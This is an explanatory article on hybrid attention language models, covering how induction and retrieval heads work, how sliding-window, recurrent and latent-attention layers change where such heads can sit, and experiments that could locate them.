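# Hybrid attention designs and whether attention-head findings carry over to them

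## Attention heads, induction, and the layers that replace full attention

A hybrid attention model is a language model in which only some layers have direct access to all the preceding text. The other layers need less computation because they use only a short stretch of recent text or a running summary of fixed size. These designs used to be experimental, but *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a general move towards them among mainstream open models.

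Hybrid designs raise a problem for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Some of the field's best-known findings about language models concern attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Certain heads continue repeated sequences, and others copy facts out of a long prompt. Researchers made most of these findings in models where every layer attends to the entire context. A hybrid might have the same heads, have them in different places, or do the same work another way, and only experiments can show which.

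### What an attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. Much of a layer's computation happens within a single position, while attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Without attention or some substitute, the model's prediction after the word "the" would be the same in every sentence.

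In the textbook version each head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key of every position $j$ up to $i$, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of the values to the residual stream by way of the fourth matrix:

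$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range.

In an attention head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention weights, and so which tokens the head attends to, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. Two heads can attend to exactly the same token and write quite different information about it, so measuring the attention weights alone doesn't show what a head writes.

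### The induction circuit on a four-token string

In the string A B C A, each letter stands for any token. A model that has picked up the pattern should predict B next. Two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction together.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. Its query at each position matches the key of the position just before, whatever token is there. This requires some position signal, and hybrids differ in which layers supply one. The head then writes the preceding token's identity into a part of the residual stream that the current token's identity does not occupy. After this step, the vector at position 2 encodes both that the token is B and that it came after A.

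The head in the later layer is the induction head, which attends based on content. At position 4, its query carries the identity of the current token, A, and its keys carry the labels that the previous-token head wrote.

| Position | Token | Label from the earlier layer | Match with the query "A" at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | low |
| 2 | B | after A | high |
| 3 | C | after B | low |
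| 4 | A | after C | low |

If the matching score is 5 and the other three are 0, the formula puts 98% of the weight on position 2. The value at that position encodes B's identity, and the output matrix raises B's logit, the raw number from which the model computes B's probability.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that one attention layer is not enough for induction, because before the previous-token step, the B at position 2 and the A at position 4 share no information for a query and key to match on. They trained about the smallest model that can do the task, with two attention layers, one head in each, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The learned matrices showed a clear pattern, with the large entries in the first layer lying along the line where each position attends to the one before it, and those in the second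 along the line where a token matches the copy that the first layer retrieved. For a simplified version of the model, with weights that start at zero and idealised data, the team proved that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. Only three of the 19 coordinates grow large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one does the matching, and one sends the result to the output. Holding the other 16 at zero left the learning curve nearly unchanged.

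That is a toy example, and a model with sixty layers and a web-scale training set could divide the work differently. In the toy example, the matching step does not depend on how the label "after A" got into the residual stream. An attention window two tokens wide could write the label, and so could any other mechanism that mixes neighbouring tokens. The matching step is much harder, because the earlier A may be fifty thousand tokens back and the match has to work for any token in the vocabulary. Removing full attention from most layers therefore threatens the matching step much more than the labelling step.

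### Scores for induction and copying

Nobody can read the weights of a large model off a plot in this way, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must do prefix matching, which means attending back to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It must also do copying, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to. A head with the second property is a copying head, wherever it attends. The tokens have to be random because, as Olsson and colleagues note, on ordinary prose a head could attend to a plausible continuation without matching anything.

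Both properties turn into numbers. For a random sequence of $T$ tokens followed by a second copy of itself, a natural induction score is the average weight that the head puts on the right target during the second copy:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} a_{i,\; i-T+1}$$

A perfect induction head scores 1. With $T = 50$, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores between 0.01 and 0.02. To test for copying, one passes a token's vector through $W_V$, $W_O$ and the model's output layer and checks whether that token's own logit rises relative to the rest. Real heads' scores fall on a continuum, though Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset far above chance.

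To support the claim that these heads matter, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 trials in which they switched off single heads. Induction heads appeared early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window the models became much better at in-context learning, measured as the difference between the prediction error at the 500th token of a text and at the 50th. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement also changed. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the improvement. For large models they had correlations and some suggestive examples, and they rated the strength of their own case as medium. In 2022 it was still a hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, though readers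 have often remembered it as an established finding.

### Retrieval heads

The second well-known kind of head came two years later, from work on long prompts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asked a question that only the sentence could answer. For each token that the model generated, they looked at where each head's largest attention weight fell. A head scored a hit if that position lay inside the needle and held the very token that the model was producing. Writing $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ hit,

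$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

so a head that hits nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads in each model, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did far less damage. In one Mistral model, masking the top heads also hurt answers to questions about news articles and step-by-step reasoning, where the model has to keep referring back to the problem. It had little effect on short answers from the model's own knowledge.

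Wu and colleagues called retrieval heads universal after testing Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 models. These models differ in size, fine-tuning and whether they use a mixture of experts, but all of them use full attention. The claim was a fair summary of the evidence in April 2024, but that evidence did not cover hybrids.

The retrieval score alone doesn't show that a head causes retrieval, because it measures where the head's largest attention weight falls and ignores what the head writes. The causal case rests on the masking experiments. An ordinary induction head should also score well. Once the model has produced the first word of the needle, the second word is the one that followed the first in the haystack, and an induction head attends to that word. Some "retrieval heads" are probably induction heads operating on longer text.

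### What the cheaper layers do

Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. During generation, the model must also keep the keys and values of every past token in memory for each layer. On long texts, memory for these stored keys and values, called the KV cache, is often the first resource to run out.

A sliding-window layer, also called a local layer, is ordinary attention with a limit on distance. Each token can attend only to the last 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so the layer's cache stops growing once the window is full. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B has 52 layers in a repeating pattern of three local layers and one full (global) layer, with a window of 2,048 tokens, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). At 100,000 tokens, its 13 global layers each hold 100,000 entries and its 39 local layers each hold 2,048, for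 a total of about 27% of what 52 full layers would hold. Information can still travel further than one window by passing through successive layers, but no local head can attend directly to a fact 3,000 tokens back. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) puts the global layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B at 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, so the first five layers are all local.

A recurrent layer reads from left to right and folds each token into a fixed-size state, which later tokens read instead of the past tokens themselves. The family includes linear attention, such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, and state-space layers such as Mamba, which update the state by different rules. Many of these layers also contain a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language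 Models* (2026), a linear-attention layer caches only the state and this small window of recent inputs, so its cache is the same size for a thousand tokens as for a million. In Qwen3.5 only a quarter of the layers have a growing cache, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) accordingly puts the model's memory footprint at about 25% of a conventional model's. In Jamba, an early hybrid with Mamba layers, one layer in eight is attention. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache of Jamba's successor, Jamba-1.5, as 9 GB at 256,000 tokens, against 80 GB for a comparable Transformer. Zamba2 2.7B has nine blocks with attention among 54 layer positions, by the count in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and those blocks share attention modules.

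A fixed-size state may not be able to hold everything exactly. Somvanshi and colleagues conclude from their review that attention still does better on tasks that depend on exact retrieval. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a hybrid that uses full attention in one layer out of four to retrieve individual tokens directly, which the paper says is hard for any finite recurrent memory to reproduce exactly. The hybrid beat a full-attention baseline on eight of nine benchmarks. These scores provide no evidence about individual heads, and the paper acknowledges that they do not show which component produced which gain.

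Multi-head latent attention (MLA) keeps full attention but stores less in memory for each token. The layer stores one small vector per token, from which all its heads rebuild their own keys and values. This vector has 576 numbers in Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and 512 in its far larger successor, Kimi K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) computes that K3's cache takes 22.9 GiB per million tokens, about 13 times less than Llama-3.1-70B's. Part of that saving comes from K3's recurrent layers, which add nothing to the cache as the text grows. MLA can also be used outside hybrids. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that uses MLA in all 61 layers of its backbone.

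Sliding-window and MLA layers still produce attention weights, so the induction and retrieval scores apply to them unchanged. Gated DeltaNet layers have no attention weights and therefore no retrieval score. The missing score reflects a limit of the measurement and isn't evidence about whether the layer retrieves. *TokenGate* (2026), a method for dropping unneeded tokens from a prompt, had the same problem on Qwen3.5. It normally adjusts attention scores, but three out of four layers had none to adjust.

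### Which models use which design

The table covers the best-known open hybrids of 2025 and 2026. The layouts for Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 come from the developers' reports, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the layout for Kimi K3 comes from Kimi's model card. The Qwen3.5 counts come from *dQwen3.5* (2026), a project that converts those models into another type of text generator. The rows for Granite 4.0 and Nemotron 3 are less reliable because they aren't based on a developer's report. They list the generally known layer types without counts.

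| Model | Layers with long reach | Other layers | Layout from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) | full attention, one layer in six (one in five in the smallest model) | sliding window | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | full attention, one layer in four (8 of 32 in the 9B model) | Gated DeltaNet | *dQwen3.5* |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | MLA, 24 of 93 layers | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 layers | Kimi |
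| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | compressed attention of two strengths | none of a separate recurrent type | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Granite 4.0, hybrid versions (IBM) | full attention in a minority of layers | Mamba-2 | – |
| Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | full attention in a minority of layers | Mamba-2 | – |

To economize further, Gemma 4 uses the same vectors as keys and values in the global layers of its larger models. Each vector is used both to find a token and to copy from it. A standard model can learn these two jobs of a head separately, but in these layers only the query and output matrices distinguish them.

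The usual vocabulary doesn't describe DeepSeek-V4 well. One of its two attention types merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, lets each query read only a selection of the merged entries, and adds a small sliding window for nearby detail. The other compresses the cache more and lets each query read all the compressed entries. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) continues this approach, with sliding windows in the first two of 40 layers and compressed sparse attention in the rest.

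Kimi has since moved partway in the same direction. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka compares K3 with K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026. K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 recurrent layers, but in the other 24 a learned selector now picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. K3.1 Pro therefore has no full attention, if that means a token can read every earlier token directly. A retrieval head in such a model can read only the positions the selector picks, so a failed retrieval could be caused by either the head or the selector.

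### Telling whether a head persists, moves or splits its work

Most of the evidence about attention heads comes from three methods. In ablation, researchers switch off a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they copy an activation from the run on one prompt into the run on another and check whether the output changes accordingly. In linear probing, they train a simple classifier on activations to find out what information can be read from them, though the model may never use that information.

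Ablation also needs care, especially when it removes whole layer types. *What Broke & Why* reports that in a model with three linear layers for each attention layer, removing the linear layers multiplies perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. This gap doesn't show that attention matters little, because removing the linear layers deletes three quarters of the network and wrecks whatever the remaining quarter was doing. Perplexity is also an average over all the text, so it is a poor measure of whether a model can still look up a phone number.

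With these tools, the claim that a type of head **persists** in a hybrid has a fairly definite meaning. Individual heads in the hybrid's attention layers must score high on repeated random tokens, for induction heads, or on the needle test, for retrieval heads. Switching off those heads must also destroy the behaviour, while switching off an equal number of other heads in the same layers must not.

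Showing that heads have relocated in a hybrid requires a comparison with a similar full-attention model, because retrieval heads have no standard position across model families. Wu and colleagues found that the pattern of retrieval scores across a model's heads correlates above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between model families. The test is therefore to measure the same scores in a hybrid and in a full-attention model with the same size and training data, and to compare each layer type's share of high-scoring heads with its share of all heads. *AnchorCredit* (2026) lists 35 sliding-window layers and seven global ones in Gemma 4 E4B, so about a sixth of its high-scoring heads would be in global layers by chance if every layer has the same number of heads.

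This test can mislead if the needle is too far back. The local layers of E4B attend only to the last 512 tokens, so if the needle is 10,000 tokens back, local heads will score zero by construction. Finding that retrieval heads are in the global layers would then only reflect the attention mask. A better experiment first repeats the random string inside the window, where both local and global heads could retrieve it, and then moves the two copies further apart.

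The main advantage of small models trained for the purpose is that a hybrid can be compared with a matched full-attention model. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained full-attention and hybrid models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters under the same set-up. Released models rarely have such a match. *dQwen3.5* uses Qwen3-1.7B, with 28 attention layers, as its full-attention control, but that model is from an earlier generation, so any difference in its heads might come from the training rather than the architecture. Studies of released models can show that a head exists at full scale and that the model depends on it.

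A head's work has **split** when the steps of a circuit are in different kinds of layer. In the induction circuit, a recurrent layer might label a token as "after A", and an attention head might match a later A to that label. Ablating either one should then stop the model from continuing a repeated sequence, but many kinds of general damage would do the same, so patching is a sharper test. A researcher can run the model on A B C D A, where the induction head at the last A should attend to B, and on B A C D A, where C comes right after A. The researcher then repeats the first run, replacing the recurrent layer's output at the third position with its output at that position from the second run. If the recurrent layer supplies the label, the head should shift some of its attention from B to C, and C should become a likelier continuation. A probe for the preceding token, applied before and after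 each layer, can suggest which layer to try first.

A hybrid might also continue the random string well even though none of its heads passes either score and ablating any small group of heads does little harm. The model would then have the skill without an induction head, and researchers would have to look for the mechanism in the recurrent state, which has no attention weights to inspect.

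## Sliding-window and global layers: where matching heads can sit

Hybrids that mix sliding-window and full attention are the easiest kind to reason about. Their layers differ mainly in how far back a token can read, so for any two positions in a text, one can work out without an experiment which heads could match them directly. Few experiments have tested whether trained heads divide the work that way.

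### The Gemma layouts and what Google tested

Google's later Gemma models use full attention in a smaller share of their layers. Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers, and its local layers have a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five local layers for every global one, beginning with a local layer, and a window of 1,024 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 4 keeps that ratio in all but its smallest model. *Graphical einops* (2026), which takes its figures from the model files, lists a 1,024-token window in 50 of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B and a 128-token window in 18 of the 36 layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Zhongguancun Academy's *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 7B model that combines a high share of local layers with a short window, using 128-token windows in 27 of its 32 layers.

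Models mix sliding-window and global layers to save memory. In a 2B test model with 32,000 tokens of context, Google DeepMind found that the KV cache added about 60% to the model's memory when every layer was global. With three sliding-window layers per global layer and a 1,024-token window, the cache added less than 15%.

Google also tested whether the saving hurts model quality by training text-only models with different ratios of local to global layers. Perplexity on held-out text barely changed, even at seven to one. Google could also shrink the window a great deal without hurting perplexity in two 2B models, one with equal numbers of local and global layers and one with three local layers per global layer. Zhongguancun Academy ran a similar comparison on 7B models trained for 10 billion tokens. The final training loss was 1.93 with full attention, 1.93 at five to one and 1.92 at three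 to one. Those models didn't have equal parameter counts, though, and the training sequences were only 4,096 tokens long, so the comparison provides little evidence about long texts.

These results are weak evidence about matching heads, because most words are predictable from the last few sentences. In *Post-Boundary Bridge*, Yang (2026) cut the context from 8,000 tokens to 128, which raised the prediction error on the text that followed by about 0.2 nats per token, or perplexity by about 22% to 24%. The increase was about the same in a full-attention model and in a sliding-window hybrid. A model could therefore lose much of its long-range matching with hardly any change in perplexity.

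Retrieval scores are more informative, but they don't isolate the effect of the layout either. On MRCR v2, a test with eight needles in 128,000 tokens, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 13.5 for Gemma 3 27B and 66.4 for Gemma 4 31B. Both models have five local layers per global one. But Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, encodes position differently in its global layers, and was trained differently, and any of these could account for the gap. Gemma 4's score does show that a five-to-one layout isn't enough by itself to make retrieval poor.

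### A phrase repeated 3,000 tokens apart

Suppose a long contract mentions the firm Halvorsen Marine, with "Halvorsen" at position 1,000 and "Marine" at position 1,001, treating each word as one token. "Halvorsen" appears again at position 4,000, and the model should predict "Marine" next. An induction head at position 4,000 has to attend to position 1,001, which is 2,999 tokens back.

In Gemma 3, a local head at position 4,000 can read only positions 2,977 to 4,000, so it puts exactly zero weight on position 1,001, however well the query and key match. A head in a global layer can read the whole text.

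The labelling step, by contrast, can happen in any local layer, because a previous-token head only needs to look back one token. One of the first five layers, all local, could write the label "after Halvorsen" at position 1,001. A head in layer 6, the first global layer, or in a later global layer could then match that label from 3,000 tokens further on, which would split the induction circuit between the two layer types.

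The mask forces only the second half of this split. A global head could also write the label, and no published count shows how often that happens in Gemma 3. Most candidate heads are local because local layers outnumber global ones five to one. But the two types of layer also encode position differently, which may affect how well their heads can pick out the preceding token.

In Gemma 2, both local and global heads can attend to the target for this phrase, because 2,999 tokens fit inside the 4,096-token window. In gpt-oss-120B, a local head cannot attend to the target once the repetition is more than 128 tokens away.

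Sharing the KV cache between layers adds a further constraint in the smallest Gemma 4 models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the sharing ratios as 20 out of 35 layers in E2B and 18 out of 42 in E4B. A head that uses another layer's keys still has its own query, but it can only match labels that were already in the residual stream when that layer computed the keys.

Being able to see the target doesn't guarantee that a global head finds it. In the four-token example of the induction circuit, a matching score of 5 against zeros elsewhere put 98% of the weight on the right position. At position 4,000 the match competes with 3,999 other tokens, and the same score gives it

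$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3999} \approx 3.6\%$$

of the weight. To get back to 98%, the score would have to rise to about 12.2. A head that works well on short strings can therefore fail on long ones simply because its match isn't sharp enough.

Matching is harder in ordinary text, where a word like "the" has hundreds of earlier occurrences in 4,000 tokens. Matching on more than one token helps. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and found that when the last two tokens both match an earlier passage, the token after that passage gets over double the attention it would get if only one had matched. A third matching token increases the attention further. In a hybrid, local layers could label each position with the two or three tokens before it, because those tokens are always inside the window.

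Local layers can also be useful after the match. Once a global head has written "Marine" into the residual stream at position 4,000, local heads in later layers can read it at any of the next thousand or so positions. A head that copies a retrieved fact to the output might therefore be local, as long as a global head first moved the fact to a nearby position.

### How far local layers can relay information

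There is a way around the window, at least in principle. A token can read something near the far edge of its window, and in the next layer a later token can read that token. Yang proves that a stack of $L$ local layers with window $w$, counting the current token as part of the window, can carry information back from at most

$$L\,(w-1)$$

positions away. Between two global layers, Gemma 3 has five local layers, so the limit is 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 tokens. The same calculation for other models gives:

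| Model | Window | Local layers in a row | Direct reach of a local head | Relay limit before the next global layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,095 | 4,095 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,024 | 5 | 1,023 | 5,115 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,024 | 5 | 1,023 | 5,115 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 512 | 5 | 511 | 2,555 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | 3 | 2,047 | 6,141 |
| ZGCM-1 | 128 | 5 | 127 | 635 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 128 | 1 | 127 | 127 |

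The row for Muse Glimmer follows the text of *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which describes three local layers per global one. The report's architecture table lists two, but the model's 52 layers would not divide evenly into groups of three.

For the Halvorsen phrase, three hops would be enough. One head could copy the label from position 1,001 to position 2,024, and another could copy it on to 3,047. A local head at position 4,000, whose window includes 3,047, could then do the match.

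Nothing at position 2,024 indicates that Halvorsen will come up again, so the model would have to carry every label forward to be ready for any repetition. It could do this with a head that, at every position, copies from exactly 1,023 positions back. After two such steps, each vector would hold three labels, its own and two inherited ones. For a phrase 30,000 tokens back, the model would need 29 copying layers before the match, and each vector would hold 30 labels alongside everything else that the residual stream has to represent. Any blurring in the attention weights would also accumulate with each copy. A global head avoids these problems because the label can stay at position 1,001 until a later query matches it.

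The evidence that relaying works badly in practice comes from small models trained for the experiment. Yang trained models with 20 layers and about 205 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens. The models were then tested on whether they could pick a token given earlier in the text from four candidates, so chance accuracy is 25%.

| Layers | Perplexity | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 local (128-token window) | 23.3 | 54.3% |
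| 15 local, 5 global | 21.3 | 76.5% |
| 20 global | 21.5 | 69.8% |

According to the formula, the all-local model could relay information across 2,540 tokens. Its accuracy is well above chance, but the score averages over fifteen distances, including easy cases near the window and hard ones far from it. Replacing a quarter of the layers with global ones raised accuracy by 22 points. The hybrid also beat the model with full attention in every layer, which suggests that a few global layers are enough for the task at this size.

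The same study tests relaying more directly with Yang's own design, which divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. Each token reads the earlier part of its own block, and tokens in the first half of a block also read the last 64 tokens of the previous block. Each extra layer then extends the relay by only 64 tokens instead of 127. With no global layers, this design scored 46.8%, against 54.3% for ordinary sliding windows. With five global layers, it scored 81.3%, against 76.5%. Shortening the relay hurt the model that depended on it but not the hybrid, as one would expect if the global layers handle the long-range lookups. Yang also points to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where rebuilding only the recent local states and keeping the cached global information reduced quality only slightly.

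These experiments measure what whole models can do, and the models are far smaller than Gemma 4 31B. The results make it plausible that matching happens in global layers, but they don't locate any matching heads.

### The Gemma-2-2B survey and the short-prompt trap

The best data on actual heads come from Gemma 2. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, surveyed all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers of eight heads each). They estimated each head's average output given only which tokens are present, then ranked the heads by how far their real output differs from that estimate. They also gave each head an induction score.

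Four of the fifteen top-ranked heads were induction heads. L15H0 (layer 15, head 0, counting from 0) had the highest induction score in the model, 0.94. L17H3, L22H4 and L4H4 were much weaker, scoring 0.37, 0.35 and 0.33 respectively. More induction heads may sit lower in the ranking, because it uses a different measure, whose correlation with induction score across all heads is only 0.45. L15H0 becomes active when the text repeats but does little on ordinary text. When Adler and colleagues measured departures one occurrence at a time instead of averaging first, only five heads in the model departed less from their expected output than L15H0 did.

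Gemma 2 strictly alternates local and global layers, so layers 15 and 17 are one type and layers 4 and 22 are the other. If the model begins with a local layer, as Gemma 3 does, then L15H0 and L17H3 are global while L4H4 and L22H4 are local. This even split is what we would expect by chance, since half the layers are global. The strongest head would be in a global layer, which fits the idea that matching belongs there, but four heads are too few to show a tendency.

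A more basic reason not to read much into these positions is that the local mask removes nothing in a text shorter than the window, so a local head can attend to everything a global head can. Adler and colleagues cut their text corpus into inputs of 512 tokens, an eighth of Gemma 2's window. On inputs of that length, the model is in effect a full-attention Transformer, and training on short stretches of text doesn't favor either type of layer for matching.

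The standard induction test has the same problem. When a random string of $T$ tokens repeats immediately, the correct target is always $T-1$ positions back, so a local head can attend to it whenever $T$ is no larger than the window. In Gemma 2, the mask makes no difference unless the string is longer than 4,096 tokens. A common choice such as $T = 50$ can't separate local from global heads in any of the models above, including gpt-oss-120B with its 128-token window.

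A short test still establishes that a head has learned to match, but it doesn't show how either type of head behaves at long range. If L4H4 is local, its score must drop to zero once the target is more than 4,095 tokens back. If L15H0 is global, it can still attend to the target, but its score of 0.94 could shrink as its attention is spread over thousands of other tokens. Surveys of full-attention models have a similar gap. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* measured its Mistral heads on stretches of about 2,000 tokens and did not measure whether the same heads do the reading at longer distances.

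Even less is known about newer models. There seems to be no head-by-head survey of induction or retrieval heads in Gemma 3, Gemma 4 or gpt-oss, and the closest studies work with whole layers. *AnchorCredit* used attention in Gemma 4 E4B to link parts of an output to the reasoning sentences behind them. Averaging all seven global layers gave 93.4% agreement, the middle three gave 91.8% and the first two gave 81.5%. This hints that the middle global layers carry much of the useful signal, but an average over a layer can't show which heads carry it.

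Two studies of gpt-oss concern attention to the first token of a text, where many heads put weight that is not needed elsewhere. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that this attention rises and falls from layer to layer in gpt-oss-20B, and suggests the alternating windows as a possible cause. In *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), shifting the residual stream at layer 10, a local layer, changed how strongly the next three global layers attended to the first token, in the same direction on all 30 test prompts. In a smaller pilot, the same kind of shift at local layer 8 had almost no effect. A local layer's output can thus steer attention in later global layers, as a split induction circuit requires, although here the attention goes to a fixed position rather than to a match.

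### A test that reaches past the window

The remedy is to move the two copies of a random string further apart, as in the test already described. For Gemma 3, the copies could be 50 tokens long and start 500, 1,000, 1,100, 3,000 and 20,000 tokens apart, separated by filler text that shares no tokens with them. At each distance, the experimenter would record every head's induction score and how often the model continues the string correctly.

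The mask forces every local head's score to zero between 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, but it doesn't determine the model's accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply at the same point, that would mean local heads had been doing much of the matching at short range and the global heads don't fully replace them. If accuracy doesn't drop, the next step is to ablate the global heads that score highest at 3,000 tokens. Another useful check is whether the same heads match at both 500 and 20,000 tokens. The patching test for a split circuit can then locate the labelling half, with a local layer in place of the recurrent one.

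Existing software makes a further test easy. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes how to put a sliding window on individual full-attention layers of a released model while it runs, using the inference engine vLLM and, for Qwen3.5, a small wrapper. In Gemma 3, an experimenter could narrow one global layer at a time to 1,024 tokens and repeat the test with the copies 3,000 tokens apart. If the model fails only when layer 12 is narrowed, it needs long-range access in that layer to make the match. If it succeeds whichever layer is narrowed, several global layers can probably do the same job, and the experimenter would have to narrow them in groups.

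The window in that method also hides the first token, so narrowing a layer could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to matching. A simple control is to run the same narrowed model with the copies only 500 tokens apart. General damage to the layer would lower accuracy there too, but losing only long-range matching would not.

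## Position encoding that differs by layer, and how it changes retrieval

In many hybrids, the local and global layers also encode position differently. Local layers usually have a strong position signal, while global layers have a weaker one or none. This difference affects which heads can form in each kind of layer, and experiments from 2026 indicate that it also changes how a model looks up a fact in its prompt.

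### RoPE and NoPE

The score between a query and a key depends only on the two vectors, so attention needs some other source of information about word order. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) supplies it by rotating the queries and keys. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between positions $i$ and $j$, before scaling, becomes

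$$\sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1} \left(q_i^{(r)}\right)^{\top} R\big((j-i)\,\omega_r\big)\, k_j^{(r)}, \qquad \omega_r = \theta^{-2r/d}$$

Here $q^{(r)}$ and $k^{(r)}$ are the pairs, $R$ is a rotation through the angle in brackets, and $\theta$ is a constant called the base, often 10,000. The formula depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them. With that base, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Attention with no explicit position encoding (NoPE) leaves out the rotation.

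Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that heads in Gemma 7B use the fast and slow pairs for different jobs. The model's previous-token heads rely on the fastest pairs. To see how such a head can work, suppose every token has the same key and the query is that key rotated back by one token position. In the fastest pair, the score for a token $D$ positions back is then proportional to $\cos(D-1)$. This is 1 for the preceding token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. It rises again to 0.96 at seven tokens back, but slower pairs score that token lower than the preceding one, which separates the two.

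Most heads in Gemma 7B depend mainly on the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions in the rotary position encoding. These pairs barely change over short distances, so a head can match nearby content almost regardless of its exact position. But with a base of 10,000, even the slowest pair makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens, so a query and key that match well when close together may not match when far apart.

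Designers can reduce the drift in global layers by raising the RoPE base, leaving the slowest pairs unrotated (a variant called p-RoPE), or using no position encoding (NoPE). When Barbero and colleagues trained 2B models from scratch, p-RoPE with three quarters of the pairs rotating reached a perplexity of 4.44 on one dataset, against 4.46 for ordinary RoPE and 4.86 for NoPE in every layer. On a second dataset, p-RoPE and RoPE tied. At that scale, p-RoPE therefore performed at least as well as RoPE, while removing position encoding from every layer made perplexity substantially worse.

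NoPE is a poor fit for local layers because, as Barbero and colleagues proved, a NoPE head can't in general learn to attend to the preceding token. Their counterexample uses repeated tokens. If the vectors at all positions are identical, so are the keys, and the head attends to every position equally. A NoPE layer deep in a hybrid can avoid this problem if earlier layers have already made the vectors differ by position. Still, in a model with RoPE in its local layers and NoPE in its global ones, the local layers are the natural place for the previous-token head, which does the labelling half of the induction circuit.

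A sliding window also removes RoPE's main weakness. With a 128-token window, a query and key are never more than 127 positions apart, however long the text is. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Cohere, proposed combining local RoPE layers with global NoPE layers, and Cohere's Command R7B uses this layout. Sebastian Raschka lists SmolLM3, Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity and Sarvam 105B among recent models that use NoPE in only some layers.

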